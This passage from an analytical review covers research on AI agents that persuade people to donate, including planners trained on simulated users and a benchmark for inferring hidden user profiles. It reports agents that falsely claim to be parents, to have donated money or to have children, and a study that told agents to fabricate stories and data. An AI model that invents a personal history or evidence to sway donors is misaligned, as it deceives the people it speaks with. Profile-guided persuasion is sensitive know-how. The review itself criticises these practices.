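Two newer studies tested whether an agent's expressed personality affects giving. *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) compared optimistic with pessimistic agents. Before the chat, participants saw a happy picture of polar bears, a distressing one or no picture. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested eight personalities by varying the agent's attitude (optimistic or pessimistic), manner (authoritative or submissive) and reasoning (emotional or rational). Both studies used GPT-4o, three-minute chats and fictional wildlife charities. After the chat, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

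| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 344 | 360 |
| Trust in the agent | Higher with optimistic agents | Higher with optimistic agents |
| Empathy with the cause | Highest with no picture | No difference between personalities |
| Donations | €5.42 with optimistic agents, €4.82 with pessimistic ones (p = 0.08) | Slightly higher with pessimistic agents (p = 0.05) |

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that use body signals, reports that these experiments changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. This is accurate for trust, but the reported differences in empathy came from the pictures, not the agent's language. In the 2025 study, participants who saw no picture donated the most.

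The 2026 paper presents its result as contradicting the earlier one, because pessimism seemed to raise donations this time. Both differences were small and neither was clearly distinguishable from chance, so tone may have little effect on giving.

In the 2026 study, people who trusted the agent more gave more, but this does not show that building trust raises donations. Each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Pessimistic agents scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on competence. If trust and competence caused those differences in giving, and nothing else changed, pessimistic agents should have collected about €0.55 less, but they collected slightly more. Either something else about pessimism raised donations, or generous people tend to rate the agent highly. Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic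 agents put people in a bad mood and that people gave to relieve it, but the study did not test this.

The personalities were also hard to convey. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified the agent's attitude, but only 59% identified its authority. Fewer than a quarter recognised the optimistic, submissive agents as submissive. A planner that chooses a personality to suit someone therefore can't assume the person will perceive it as intended.

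Neither study matched the agent's tone to the person, so neither shows whether optimism works better with some donors and pessimism with others. Their results give little reason to expect that a generally warmer agent will raise more money.

### When people believe the partner is an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports a different effect of perceived identity from the Jessie experiment. In studies with S. Jung, participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the model persuaded them more.

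Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a partner they can't persuade. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many described its positions as fixed in advance or said it could not hold a real opinion.

Tormala and Lu explain a similar result differently. Stanford University (2025) reports that they found people more receptive to opposing messages when they believed the messages came from an AI, because people considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. However, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI.

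Tomaino's experiments are better evidence about the effect of believing that a chat partner is an AI, because the researchers told people what to believe and kept the source of the replies the same. In 2020, many people who thought Jessie was a bot had probably noticed it failing. They also used more words such as "but" and "not", which may indicate more disagreement. People talking to a modern language model have fewer reasons to associate AI with bad conversation.

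The two tasks also differ in that refusing a person who asks for money can feel awkward, while disagreeing about exercise does not. Believing that their partner is an AI could therefore make people both less inclined to argue and less pressured to donate. To find out which effect is stronger, an experimenter would have to assign what participants believe about their partner and ask for real donations in conversations of equal quality.

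The answer matters for laws that require bots to identify themselves, such as the one California introduced for commercial chatbots in 2019. Shi and colleagues argued that disclosure protects people because those who recognised the bot were less receptive to its personal questions. Tomaino's results suggest that disclosure could also lower people's resistance. People are still entitled to know what they are talking to, even if knowing may not protect them from persuasion.

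### Invented parents and invented gifts

A labelled agent can still make false claims about itself. In a published example from TRIP, a strategy planner trained on simulated users, the agent falsely tells a potential donor that it is a parent ("As a parent myself") and that it has given $100.

Similarly, when a user in one sample conversation mentioned having two children, Jessie said it wondered what it would do if it were raising "my kids" in Syria. The user gave $2. Jessie's software took its appeals from human fundraisers, some of whom had families. The fundraisers could also donate part of their own pay, so their promises to match a gift could be sincere. Jessie had no children or pay, so the same statements were false when it repeated them.

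The TRIP agent's claims are deceptive in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense, because they invite a donor to believe, falsely, that the agent understands a parent's worries and thought the charity worth $100 of its own money. The first belief can create a sense of shared experience, and the second looks like evidence about the charity, because people who give away $100 usually have some confidence in where it is going. If a donor warms to the agent for these reasons, a higher rapport score partly measures how well the deception worked.

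More than a third of the people who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought it was human, so some may take its claim to have children literally rather than as a friendly way of speaking. People who know it is software may still enjoy the friendly tone, since people often treat computers as social partners, but the agent could be just as friendly without inventing a family. An experimenter could measure what the invention adds by giving one group an invented biography and another an equally warm, truthful message, then comparing the results.

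The charity experiments with GPT-4o don't provide that comparison. Genç and colleagues instructed all eight agents in the 2026 study to fabricate realistic data or stories. The emotional agents, which were told to use personal stories, did not raise significantly more than the rational ones, and participants considered them less competent. But the rational agents could invent statistics, so the study compared different kinds of fabrication.

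A charitable purpose doesn't remove the problem either. The money may help children, but the donor has still based part of the decision on something false.

An honest agent can tell someone else's story and say whose it is. RAP partly did this when it said it had heard from someone who replaced birthday presents with donations. That is truthful only if the donor exists and the agent doesn't imply that it spoke with them. RAP was less careful elsewhere in its agenda and offered to donate $2 of its own money.

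The children's hospital could give its agent a real parent's account, with permission, and have the agent say that it came from a parent. If Ruth asked whether the agent had children, it could reply that it is a program the hospital uses to answer questions about the appeal. It could acknowledge her disappointment with the earlier charity without claiming to have felt the same. It could offer a matching gift only if a sponsor had agreed to pay.

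Such an agent could also discuss the accounts. Stanford University describes an experiment in which readers evaluated political appeals without knowing who had written them. They credited the human-written appeals with narrative and personal experience, and found the model-written ones persuasive because of their logical reasoning and clear presentation of facts.

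## TRIP and UDP: strategy planners trained on simulated users

Jessie and RAP took everyone through the same agenda. A strategy planner instead chooses a strategy at each turn. Since 2023, several research groups have tested planners on the donation task from Persuasion for Good. They train and score the planners mostly on simulated users, because a planner may need hundreds of practice conversations. Earlier planners use only the text of the conversation. TRIP (2024) and UDP (2025) extend them with a user model and aim to choose strategies for the individual.

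### Planning without a user model

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* introduced GDP-Zero, which needs no training. Before each reply it imagines ways the conversation could continue, with one language model playing every part. The model proposes strategies, writes the persuader's message and the user's answer, and then answers several times, as the user, whether it would like to donate. GDP-Zero repeats this many times, each time following the strategy *a* with the highest score:

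Q(a) + c√N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of strategy a so far, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all strategies, and c sets how strongly the search favours strategies it has rarely tried. After the search, the agent uses the strategy it tried most. GDP-Zero stores sequences of strategies instead of exact sentences and keeps rewriting the simulated messages, so one improbable reply from the simulated user affects the rest of the search less.

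ChatGPT judged GDP-Zero's replies against its own unplanned ones at 154 points in the corpus. It chose the planned reply 51% of the time after 5 rounds of search and 59% after 50 rounds, which took 740 seconds. People who chatted with GDP-Zero rated it more convincing and less manipulative than those who chatted with plain ChatGPT rated ChatGPT. The average probability of donating was 0.79 in the GDP-Zero group and 0.73 in the ChatGPT group, but with 40 and 35 survey responses, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.17.

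*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPDPP, a small language model trained in advance to read the conversation and pick the next strategy. The software turns that choice into a written instruction, which a large language model follows in its next message. The small model first learns to imitate the strategy labels in human conversations. It then explores strategies in simulations where one large model plays the agent, another plays the user and a third judges whether the agent has reached its goal. Only the small model changes during training, so a developer can replace it for a new task without changing the large model. Deng and colleagues tested PPDPP on price negotiation, emotional support and tutoring, and later groups adapted it to donations.

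### TRIP: training on varied users

In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built the wildfire planner, made two changes to this design. They added a user model, in which GPT-3.5 reads the conversation at each turn and writes down what the user seems to want and what they will probably say next. A small planner reads these notes and the conversation, then picks one of the ten strategies from Persuasion for Good.

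The TRIP team also trained the planner on 40 simulated users instead of one. Each user has a persona that combines one Big Five personality trait with one of four decision-making styles. Each also has instructions for resisting persuasion, for example by questioning the charity's honesty, stalling or pleading their own needs. The team created 300 users in the same way for the tests.

After each turn, the software asks the simulated user whether they would be interested in donating. A yes ends the conversation and earns the planner a reward of 1. If ten turns pass without a yes, the reward is −1. The planner also loses 0.1 per turn, which encourages it to finish quickly. If the last turn carries no per-turn penalty, as in PPDPP, the total reward is 0.7 for a yes on turn four, 0.1 for a yes on turn ten and −1.9 for a failure. This measure of success is generous because simulated users give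 up no money by saying yes and have up to ten chances to do so, whereas many people in the human corpus promised money and then gave none.

The planner learns by a standard method called REINFORCE. After a practice conversation, the method makes each chosen strategy more likely in similar situations if the rewards that followed were high, and less likely if they were low. In symbols:

θ ← θ + α Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

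θ stands for the planner's adjustable numbers, α sets the size of each adjustment, and Rₜ is the total reward from turn t to the end. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the planner gives to strategy aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing θ raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Deng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both print a minus sign where this formula has a plus sign. Taken literally, their version would train the planner to avoid the strategies that had led to donations. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since both planners improved with training.

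TRIP got 55.3% of the 300 test users to agree, compared with 32.3% for PPDPP and 9.3% for a plain language model with no planner. Two other versions of TRIP, one without the user model and one without the varied training, help identify the source of the gain. PPDPP serves as the version with neither.

| | One training user | 40 training users |
|---|---|---|
| No user model | 0.323 | 0.513 |
| User model | 0.440 | 0.553 |

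Most of the gain came from varied training, which added 0.19 without the user model and 0.113 with it. The user model added 0.117 when the planner had trained on a single user, but only 0.04 when it had trained on 40. In a version trained on ten personas, it added 0.003. This may be because a planner trained on varied users learns to pick up relevant clues from the conversation itself, which leaves little for GPT-3.5's notes to add. The gain of 0.04 amounts to 12 users out of 300, and its margin of error is about 0.08 if the two sets of results are independent, so the benefit is uncertain.

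The team also tested price negotiation, where removing the user model slightly raised the share of conversations that ended in a deal, from 0.689 to 0.699, but the agent got worse prices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that modelling the seller closely made the agent bargain harder for its own benefit, which may have put some sellers off.

The researchers argue for tailoring strategies to users because PPDPP's results were uneven. It succeeded with 47% of open simulated users but only 12% of neurotic ones. This doesn't show that these users need different strategies, since some may resist every approach. The differences also partly reflect how GPT-3.5 portrays each trait. For example, PPDPP succeeded with only 18% of agreeable simulated users, although agreeable people in the human corpus were more likely than others to donate.

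The strategies TRIP chose are better evidence of tailoring. The team represented each conversation's sequence of strategies as a point and measured the distances between points. For TRIP, the average distance was 16.1 between users with the same persona and 20.3 between users with different personas. For PPDPP, the same-persona distance was the larger one, at 19.4 compared with 17.3. TRIP's choices therefore seem to depend on the type of user. However, the team measured distances using t-SNE, a method of visualising complex data, which can distort them, so the sizes of these gaps mean little.

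The language model's message also may not match the strategy the planner selects. In one published conversation, a user with an openness persona doubts that the money will reach children, and TRIP's planner selects an emotional appeal. The language model instead writes that the charity is reputable and more than 100 years old, which is effectively a credibility appeal. For a user whose persona features neuroticism, the planner selects a personal story, and the model falsely writes that it is a parent.

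Zhang and colleagues also hired 20 crowdworkers to talk with TRIP, PPDPP and the plain model about donations and prices, and collected 50 conversations for each agent. TRIP performed best on both tasks, while PPDPP did not consistently beat the plain model. This test is more informative than comparing transcripts because the agents had to respond to real people. But with 50 conversations, each success rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, and more when the same people contribute several conversations. The team scored whether people agreed, not whether they paid. They also didn't test a version of TRIP without its user model on people, so TRIP's lead could come entirely from training on varied simulated users.

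### UDP: inferring a persona and predicting the reaction

*Simulating Before Planning* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that general personality types are too remote from the task. UDP therefore uses 16 personas designed for charity appeals. Each is well off or short of money, compassionate or dismissive, rational or emotional, and easy or hard to persuade. GPT-3.5 turned these personas into 400 detailed profiles for training and 80 for testing, and GPT-4o-mini played the users.

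UDP works in three stages at each turn:

1. It estimates which of the 16 personas the user has. A diffusion model, the kind of model that makes images by gradually removing noise, starts from random numbers and removes a tenth of the noise after each of up to ten turns, guided by what the user has said so far. UDP compares the result with numerical descriptions of the 16 personas and picks the closest.
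2. It predicts how this user would react to each available strategy. The prediction is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a reply, not the reply itself.
3. A small planner combines the conversation, the estimated persona, the strategies and the predicted reactions, and gives each strategy a probability.

The second stage assumes that users with the same persona follow similar paths through a conversation. It represents the path by a Brownian bridge, a random walk with a fixed start and end. The end is the persona. With z standing for the numbers that represent the user's last reply, s for those of a candidate strategy and p for those of the persona, the predicted reaction at turn t of at most T is

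[(T − t)(z + s) + p] / (T − t + 1)

In a ten-turn conversation, the persona has a weight of 1/9 at turn two and 1/2 at turn nine. At turn ten it has all the weight, so UDP predicts the same reaction whatever strategy it considers. This follows from using a bridge, but it is hard to defend as a description of people, who can still react badly to the last thing an agent says.

A model judge reads the conversation and answers "refused" (scored −1), "neutral" (−0.5), "positive" (0.1) or "agree" (1). The software collects ten of these votes and counts the conversation as a success if their average exceeds 0.6. Seven votes for "agree" and three for "neutral" average 0.55, so the conversation fails despite the majority for "agree". If the three neutral votes were "positive" instead, the average would be 0.73 and the conversation would succeed. All ten votes come from one model reading the same conversation,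 so they measure how consistently it answers, but averaging them can't correct a mistake it makes every time.

He and colleagues wanted UDP to practise more with difficult users during training. Each persona has a weight that determines how often the software selects it, and all the weights start equal. The printed rule adds 1 to a persona's weight after a success and subtracts 1 after a failure, which would have the opposite effect. A persona that says yes 80% of the time would gain an average of 0.6 per conversation, while one that says yes 20% of the time would lose 0.6, so training would shift towards easy users. Either the signs are misprinted or the system did the reverse of what its designers intended. This part of the training raised UDP's success rate from 0.563 to 0.598, but the printed formula leaves it unclear whether the gain came from more practice with difficult users or with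 easy ones.

On the 80 test users, UDP succeeded in 0.598 of conversations and TRIP in 0.495. Removing the predicted reactions lowered UDP's score to 0.525, and removing the persona estimate as well lowered it to 0.500. Together, the two parts of the user model added nearly 0.1, a larger share than in TRIP, but persona information alone accounted for only 0.025, or two users in 80. He and colleagues did not try giving the planner another user's persona, which would help to separate the value of knowing the user from the value of having extra trained components.

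The reaction predictor didn't help on every task. In emotional support conversations, UDP scored 0.791 with it and 0.832 without it. In the comparison with other systems, UDP's overall result on this task is also 0.832, which matches the version without the predictor.

UDP has an advantage that it would lose with real users, because the 16 personas it chooses between are the same 16 that generated its simulated users. It learned to recognise them from 800 simulated conversations labelled with the correct persona. Its guesses improved as conversations went on, while ChatGPT's showed no such trend. A real donor has no correct label, since they may be short of money one month and comfortable the next, or compassionate towards children but dismissive of large charities. One of the four persona features is how hard the user is to persuade, so recognising the persona partly means recognising a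 result that the profile already makes likely.

For their human evaluation, He and colleagues asked three annotators to compare UDP's and TRIP's responses in the 80 test cases. The annotators found UDP more persuasive in 28.3% of comparisons and TRIP more persuasive in 14.6%, with ties in the rest. Overall, they preferred UDP in 20.8% and TRIP in 10.4%. But the annotators were judging responses to simulated users, so the evaluation didn't test whether UDP could infer a real person's persona or persuade them to donate.

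### The same planners with different simulated users

He and colleagues also ran TRIP and several older systems with their own simulated users, so readers can check whether results carry over from one simulated population to another. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set of scores. Its simulator, Cog-Sim, tracks each user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions during the conversation. The table gives the donation success rates. ProCoT uses no training and has the language model analyse the conversation before choosing a strategy. CSTPO is the planner that Ma and colleagues trained in Cog-Sim.

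| | TRIP's users | UDP's users | Cog-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.093 | 0.445 | 0.450 |
| ProCoT | 0.183 | 0.543 | 0.440 |
| GDP-Zero | 0.247 | 0.328 | |
| PPDPP | 0.323 | 0.463 | 0.430 |
| TRIP | 0.553 | 0.495 | |
| UDP | | 0.598 | |
| CSTPO | | | 0.460 |

TRIP leads the plain model by 46 percentage points with its own simulated users, but by only 5 with UDP's. ProCoT scored a third as much as TRIP in the first test but scored higher than TRIP in the second. GDP-Zero goes from well above the plain model to well below it, and PPDPP's 23-point lead disappears in Cog-Sim. In each column, the system built by that column's researchers scores highest.

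The columns differ in more than their simulated users. He and colleagues use their ten-vote rule, while Zhang and colleagues ask the user directly about donating. The language models also differ. The plain model in Cog-Sim is GPT-5.5, which is much stronger than the models available in 2024 and may already do most of what a planner would prompt it to do. The table can't separate the effects of these differences, but any of them would make the size of a planner's advantage depend on the test as well as the planner.

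The results from He and colleagues also don't support the earlier evidence that TRIP tailors its choice of strategy to the user. They measured differences in how often each agent used each strategy, with zero meaning identical use. For UDP, the average difference was 0.052 between conversations with the same persona and 0.193 between personas. For TRIP, it was 0.078 within a persona and only 0.033 between personas. PPDPP, which has no user model, varied more between personas than TRIP did, at 0.212. In TRIP's own evaluation, TRIP varied more than PPDPP.

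Cog-Sim also assumes that only attempts to influence can change the simulated user's beliefs, desires and intentions. A classifier sorts each message from the agent into an attempt to influence, a question or social talk. Questions and social talk can change the user's emotions and draw out information, but can't directly make the user more willing to give. A planner trained on Cog-Sim will therefore learn to ask questions mainly so it can use the answers. The assumption may be reasonable for charity appeals, but it is the designers' choice rather than a finding about people.

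CSTPO changes what a planner learns from. Older planners receive credit for choosing, say, a logical appeal, even if the language model words it badly. CSTPO splits the credit in two:

Q − V = (U − V) + (Q − U)

V is the expected result before the agent chooses a strategy or wording, U is the expected result after it chooses the strategy, and Q is the expected result after it also chooses the wording. If these are 0.40, 0.46 and 0.43, the strategy raises the expected result by 0.06 and the wording lowers it by 0.03. The software estimates these values by returning to the same point in a conversation and trying two strategies with two wordings each. During training, the estimates also draw on the simulated user's hidden beliefs, but the finished agent has access only to the conversation.

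This training raised the number of successes by a small model, with 14 billion parameters, from 42 to 46 in 100 test conversations. GPT-5.5 without a planner succeeded in 45. After training, the share of the agent's strategies that press for a commitment rose from 25.8% to 33.6%. The agent could make this overall shift without tailoring its approach to individual users.

Five graduate students also compared conversations without knowing which agent had produced them. They judged CSTPO more persuasive than PPDPP running on GPT-5.5, and CSTPO's win rate was 21 percentage points higher than its loss rate. As in UDP's evaluation, the judges read the conversations rather than taking part as potential donors. Ma and colleagues call for tests across several simulators and with people, to establish whether gains in simulation lead to better real conversations.

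### Deeper search, personality estimates and predicted objections

In *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) returned to planning without training or a user model. Their system, NRPA-GD, simulates conversations to the end, finds the best sequence of strategies and makes those strategies more likely in the next round of simulations. On GDP-Zero's donation test, a model judge preferred NRPA-GD's replies to ChatGPT's in 68.6% of comparisons after a 239-second search and in 77.5% after 1,039 seconds. The figure for GDP-Zero was 58.7% after 636 seconds.

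NRPA-GD also succeeded in every test conversation in emotional support, tutoring and price negotiation, so adding a user model could not have raised its success rate. The result also suggests how simulation can help search. The same language models serve as both the dialogue agent and the user, so the planner can rehearse with a simulated user very close to the one in the test. This advantage would not carry over to conversations with real people, because the agent has no copy of them to rehearse with.

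The system of Zeng and colleagues, published in January 2026, bases its planning on a changing estimate of personality. The estimate represents 32 characteristics from the Persuasion for Good questionnaires as 81 numbers, one for each of 25 scores and eight for each of 7 categorical characteristics. The planner uses Q-learning to estimate the total future reward of each of the 27 strategies, then chooses the strategy with the highest estimate. To carry out that strategy, the system usually retrieves a suitable message from the human conversations instead of writing a new one.

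The simulated donors sometimes respond out of role. In a published example, the agent asks how much the user would like to donate, and the user answers, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" This reads like a fundraiser's question, but the classifier records it as a user naming an amount.

The predicted rewards are a more serious weakness. When checked against the human conversations, the reward models explained 1.5% of the variation in agreement, 15.5% in donations and 6.3% in changes of mind, and the figure for agreement was not distinguishable from zero. The personality estimate generally raised the predicted rewards, but agreement is predicted so poorly that a gain in predicted agreement is almost no evidence of real agreement. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the reward and personality predictors can carry over into the planner, and they did not test the planner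 on people.

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) models the persuadee's objections instead of their personality. A language model lists three claims that someone might raise against the agent's position, and a small trained classifier estimates from the conversation how strongly the persuadee agrees with each. For Ruth, the claims might include that charities waste money and that the state should pay for hospitals. If the agent could tell that she holds only the first view, it would know to answer that one.

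The persuader is a language model with 3 billion parameters, and it learns to use these estimates by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on how the persuadee rates both the claim and its opposite on scales from 0 to 4. The agreement score is

S = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

Using both ratings guards against a persuadee that agrees with everything. An improvement counts as a share of the improvement still possible, so moving S from 0.25 to 0.5 earns a third of a point, while moving it from 0.75 to 0.875 earns half a point. The reward covers only the change after a single turn, because Han and colleagues found training on whole conversations too difficult. A question whose effect comes three turns later therefore earns nothing when the agent asks it, so ToMAP adapts to the persuadee but doesn't learn to plan ahead the way PPDPP and TRIP do.

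Their experiments give the clearest measure in this group of how much a persuader gains from information about the listener. The figures below are average shifts in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, across three collections of debate topics. All of them come from the same pair of persuader and persuadee models.

| What the persuader trained with | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 14.7 |
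| Likely objections | 11.9 |
| Likely objections and estimated agreement with each | 19.2 |
| Likely objections and true agreement with each | 19.4 |

Giving the persuader only a list of objections made it worse. Adding the persuadee's estimated views raised the shift by more than 7 points, and the estimates worked almost as well as the true answers. The untrained model did not improve when given the same information, so the model needed training to use it.

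The benefit was less reliable with persuadees not used in training. Against Llama 3.1, the persuader achieved a shift of 11.3 points with estimates and 12.9 without them. Against Phi-4, estimates raised the shift from 16.2 to 22.0 points, but the untrained model reached 21.5. A second persuader, built from a different model, benefited from estimates on average with each of the three persuadees, though by less than two points against Llama 3.1.

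The persuadees in these experiments also vary less than people do. Each is a standard language model instructed to begin by opposing the claim, and the main difference between conversations is the topic. ToMAP learned to detect where such a model's opposition is weak, but the experiments do not show whether it could do so with two people who oppose the same claim for different reasons.

Han and colleagues checked their measure of success with human experts, who read 100 of the conversations and judged what the persuadee thought at the end. The experts' judgements matched the persuadee's own ratings in 78% of cases, so the ratings are a fair summary of what the persuadee wrote. The test did not cover the experts' own opinions on the topics.

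## Ψ-Bench: inferring a hidden profile during the conversation

ToMAP estimates which objections a persuadee has to a single claim. Two of its three creators also worked on *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether an agent can work out what sort of person it is talking to. The benchmark gives simulated users detailed profiles, hides the profiles from the persuader and compares how well ten language models persuade these users. The researchers also trained a separate model to infer the profile from the conversation, and they tried giving the persuader a wrong profile, which the tests of UDP did not do.

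### Three scenarios and a stubborn user

The benchmark contains 690 opening messages in three scenarios:

- In 500 debates, the user states an opinion and the persuader argues against it. The opinions come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views and award a "delta" to replies that succeed.
- In 90 consultations, the user describes a psychological problem and the persuader, acting as a therapist, tries to bring about a more positive outlook.
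- In 100 requests, the persuader plays an old friend who asks a busy user for a favour, such as a lift to the airport.

A debate profile covers education, occupation, hobbies, personality, political views and three aspects of speaking style. The other scenarios add age, gender, religion, family and cultural identity. For the debates, the language model DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote each profile from the topics the forum poster followed and from measurements of their writing, such as sentence length and emotional tone. Such data rarely reveal someone's job, so the researchers told the model to choose one plausible value for anything it couldn't determine. A profile may therefore describe a laboratory technician when the real poster had a different job.

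DeepSeek-v3.2 also plays the user. Language models tend to be easy to persuade in this role. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies that found simulated users predictable, cooperative and unusually well organised in their writing. Han and colleagues therefore added a line to every profile to make the user resist. The simulated debaters hold firm, the patients fear that change will hurt them, and the busy friends prefer to keep out of other people's lives.

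The user speaks first, and three exchanges follow. Before each message, the persuader writes a private note about its strategy, so the same model plans and talks. DeepSeek-v3.2 then reads the conversation and the hidden profile and gives three scores from 1 to 9. Quality measures how good the persuader's messages are overall, personalisation measures how well they suit this user, and effect measures how far the user moved.

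The same score on the effect scale means different things in different scenarios. In a debate, a 5 means the user now leans towards the persuader's view but has reservations. In a request, it means the user agrees to part of the favour or offers to help later. The consultation scale is stricter: the persuader scores only a 1 if the patient finds the advice reasonable and decides to try it, with some doubts. An average across scenarios therefore combines scores that represent different degrees of persuasion.

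### How the ten models scored

Most models wrote good messages. Of the 30 quality scores, 23 exceed 7. The effect scores are lower and more varied.

| Persuader | Debate | Consultation | Request | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.12 | 5.37 | 5.88 | 5.79 |
| Qwen3-80B-A3B | 4.20 | 6.10 | 5.85 | 5.38 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 5.71 | 6.04 | 3.92 | 5.22 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 5.89 | 5.77 | 3.66 | 5.11 |
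| GPT-5-mini | 5.27 | 5.37 | 4.11 | 4.92 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 4.68 | 6.01 | 3.98 | 4.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.30 | 5.10 | 4.21 | 4.54 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.81 | 5.25 | 3.34 | 4.47 |
| Grok-4-fast | 4.57 | 4.94 | 3.05 | 4.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.51 | 4.53 | 4.12 | 4.05 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the models argue well but struggle to persuade realistic users. This slightly understates the performance of GPT-5.1, whose score of 6.12 in debates means that the average user ended up leaning towards its position. The level of the scores also depends on how stubborn the researchers made the users, so the benchmark can rank persuaders but can't show how often they would succeed with real people. The ranking also changes with the task, as Qwen3-80B-A3B did best in consultations but second worst in debates.

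Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, effect scores had a correlation of 0.77 with personalisation scores and 0.75 with quality scores. The researchers present understanding the individual as a key bottleneck, but a difference of 0.02 across 30 data points doesn't show that personalisation is more closely related to effect than quality is. One judge also gave all three scores, so a conversation's strength in one respect may have raised its scores in the others.

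A longer version of the debates casts more doubt on the bottleneck. Five models argued for six exchanges, and the judge scored the conversation after each. The stronger models kept becoming more persuasive, while the weaker ones levelled off and sometimes repeated themselves. Personalisation stopped improving before effect did, so something other than better tailoring probably produced the later gains. The persuader may have had time for more arguments, or the simulated user may have given way under repeated pressure.

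The published conversations do include some adaptation to what the user says. One user believes that life is a show people put on for their own amusement. GPT-5.1 objects that nobody could ever prove this theory wrong, and the user admits that this is a problem for them as a lab technician used to testable models. GPT-5.1 builds on that remark by suggesting that the user keep the idea as a way of coping with stress but give it up as a description of reality, and the user agrees. This resembles how the hospital's agent used Ruth's bookkeeping, except that here the user volunteered the fact.

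The researchers count another, less convincing example as a success. The user begins by claiming that political protests deepen social division. By the end, the user accepts that protests may influence lawyers and courts, but still maintains that they fuel polarisation.

The scores don't establish that the persuasion was honest either. The quality criteria for debates concern organisation and logic, and the judge doesn't look anything up, so a well-organised argument with an invented statistic could score highly. Han and colleagues nevertheless treat quality scores above 6 as a sign that the models rarely made up evidence.

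### Training a model to infer the profile

The researchers next gave the persuader the user's full profile and told it to use it. This raised effect for all ten models, by 18.24% on average, and personalisation by 41.19%. A real conversation would not come with such a profile, so they trained a profile analyser to reconstruct it from the user's messages. After each exchange, the persuader could read the analyser's latest estimate.

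The analyser began as Qwen3-4B, a small language model. For each of 6,400 training examples it read part of a debate, ranging from the opening message alone to all three exchanges, and wrote several versions of the profile. The training made the better versions more likely. It scored each one with

r = (1/K) Σ sim(pₖ, qₖ) + 0.1f

Here K is the number of entries in the profile, pₖ is the true entry, qₖ is the analyser's guess, and f rewards output in the required format. To calculate sim, another model converts pₖ and qₖ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the lists. Guessing "nurse" should therefore score higher than guessing "accountant" if the true occupation is "doctor".

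The analyser reached an average similarity of 55% on debates it hadn't trained on, compared with 45% for Qwen3-4B without the training and 52% for DeepSeek-v4-pro, the best of the larger models. Effect rose by an average of 9.1% across the two persuaders tested with the trained analyser's guesses. The increase was about 5% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

Even a wrong profile scores well above zero, so a similarity of 55% doesn't mean that 55% of the profile is right. For their control condition, the researchers searched their database for the profile least similar to the true one, and these wrong profiles scored between 43% and 48%. Two phrases about a person's job, for example, have something in common whatever the jobs are. In debates, where wrong profiles scored 47%, the analyser covered only 10% to 15% of the distance between a wrong profile and a perfect one.

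Some of that progress may not come from learning about the individual user. Education and political views vary little between the profiles. Both debate profiles that Han and colleagues print give the user moderate political views and a bachelor's degree in science or technology. An analyser could raise its score by learning to give these common answers for everyone. Comparing the analyser with a single average profile would show how much it had learned about particular users, but the researchers don't report this.

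### What wrong profiles did

The researchers attribute the larger effect to accurate information about the user, because wrong profiles helped little on average. The results for individual scenarios are more mixed.

| Persuader | Profile it received | Debate | Consultation | Request | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 3.51 | 4.53 | 4.12 | 4.05 |
| | Wrong | 3.67 | 4.52 | 3.02 | 3.74 |
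| | Trained analyser's guess | 4.04 | 4.58 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| | True | 4.63 | 4.69 | 5.09 | 4.80 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | None | 4.81 | 5.25 | 3.34 | 4.47 |
| | Wrong | 5.17 | 5.44 | 3.08 | 4.56 |
| | Trained analyser's guess | 5.70 | 5.64 | 3.82 | 5.05 |
| | True | 5.87 | 5.50 | 4.53 | 5.30 |

In debates, DeepSeek-v3.2's effect rose from 4.81 to 5.17 with a wrong profile and to 5.87 with the true one. About a third of the gain therefore did not require accurate information. This may be because every profile came with an instruction to make the message acceptable to that particular person, and trying to do so may improve the message for anyone.

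In requests, by contrast, wrong profiles did harm. Qwen3-8B lost 1.10 points with a wrong profile and gained 0.97 with the true one. If it always received one or the other, the profile would have to be right more than 53% of the time to be better than no profile. In the human experiments on volunteering and political appeals, a mismatch also hurt more than a match helped.

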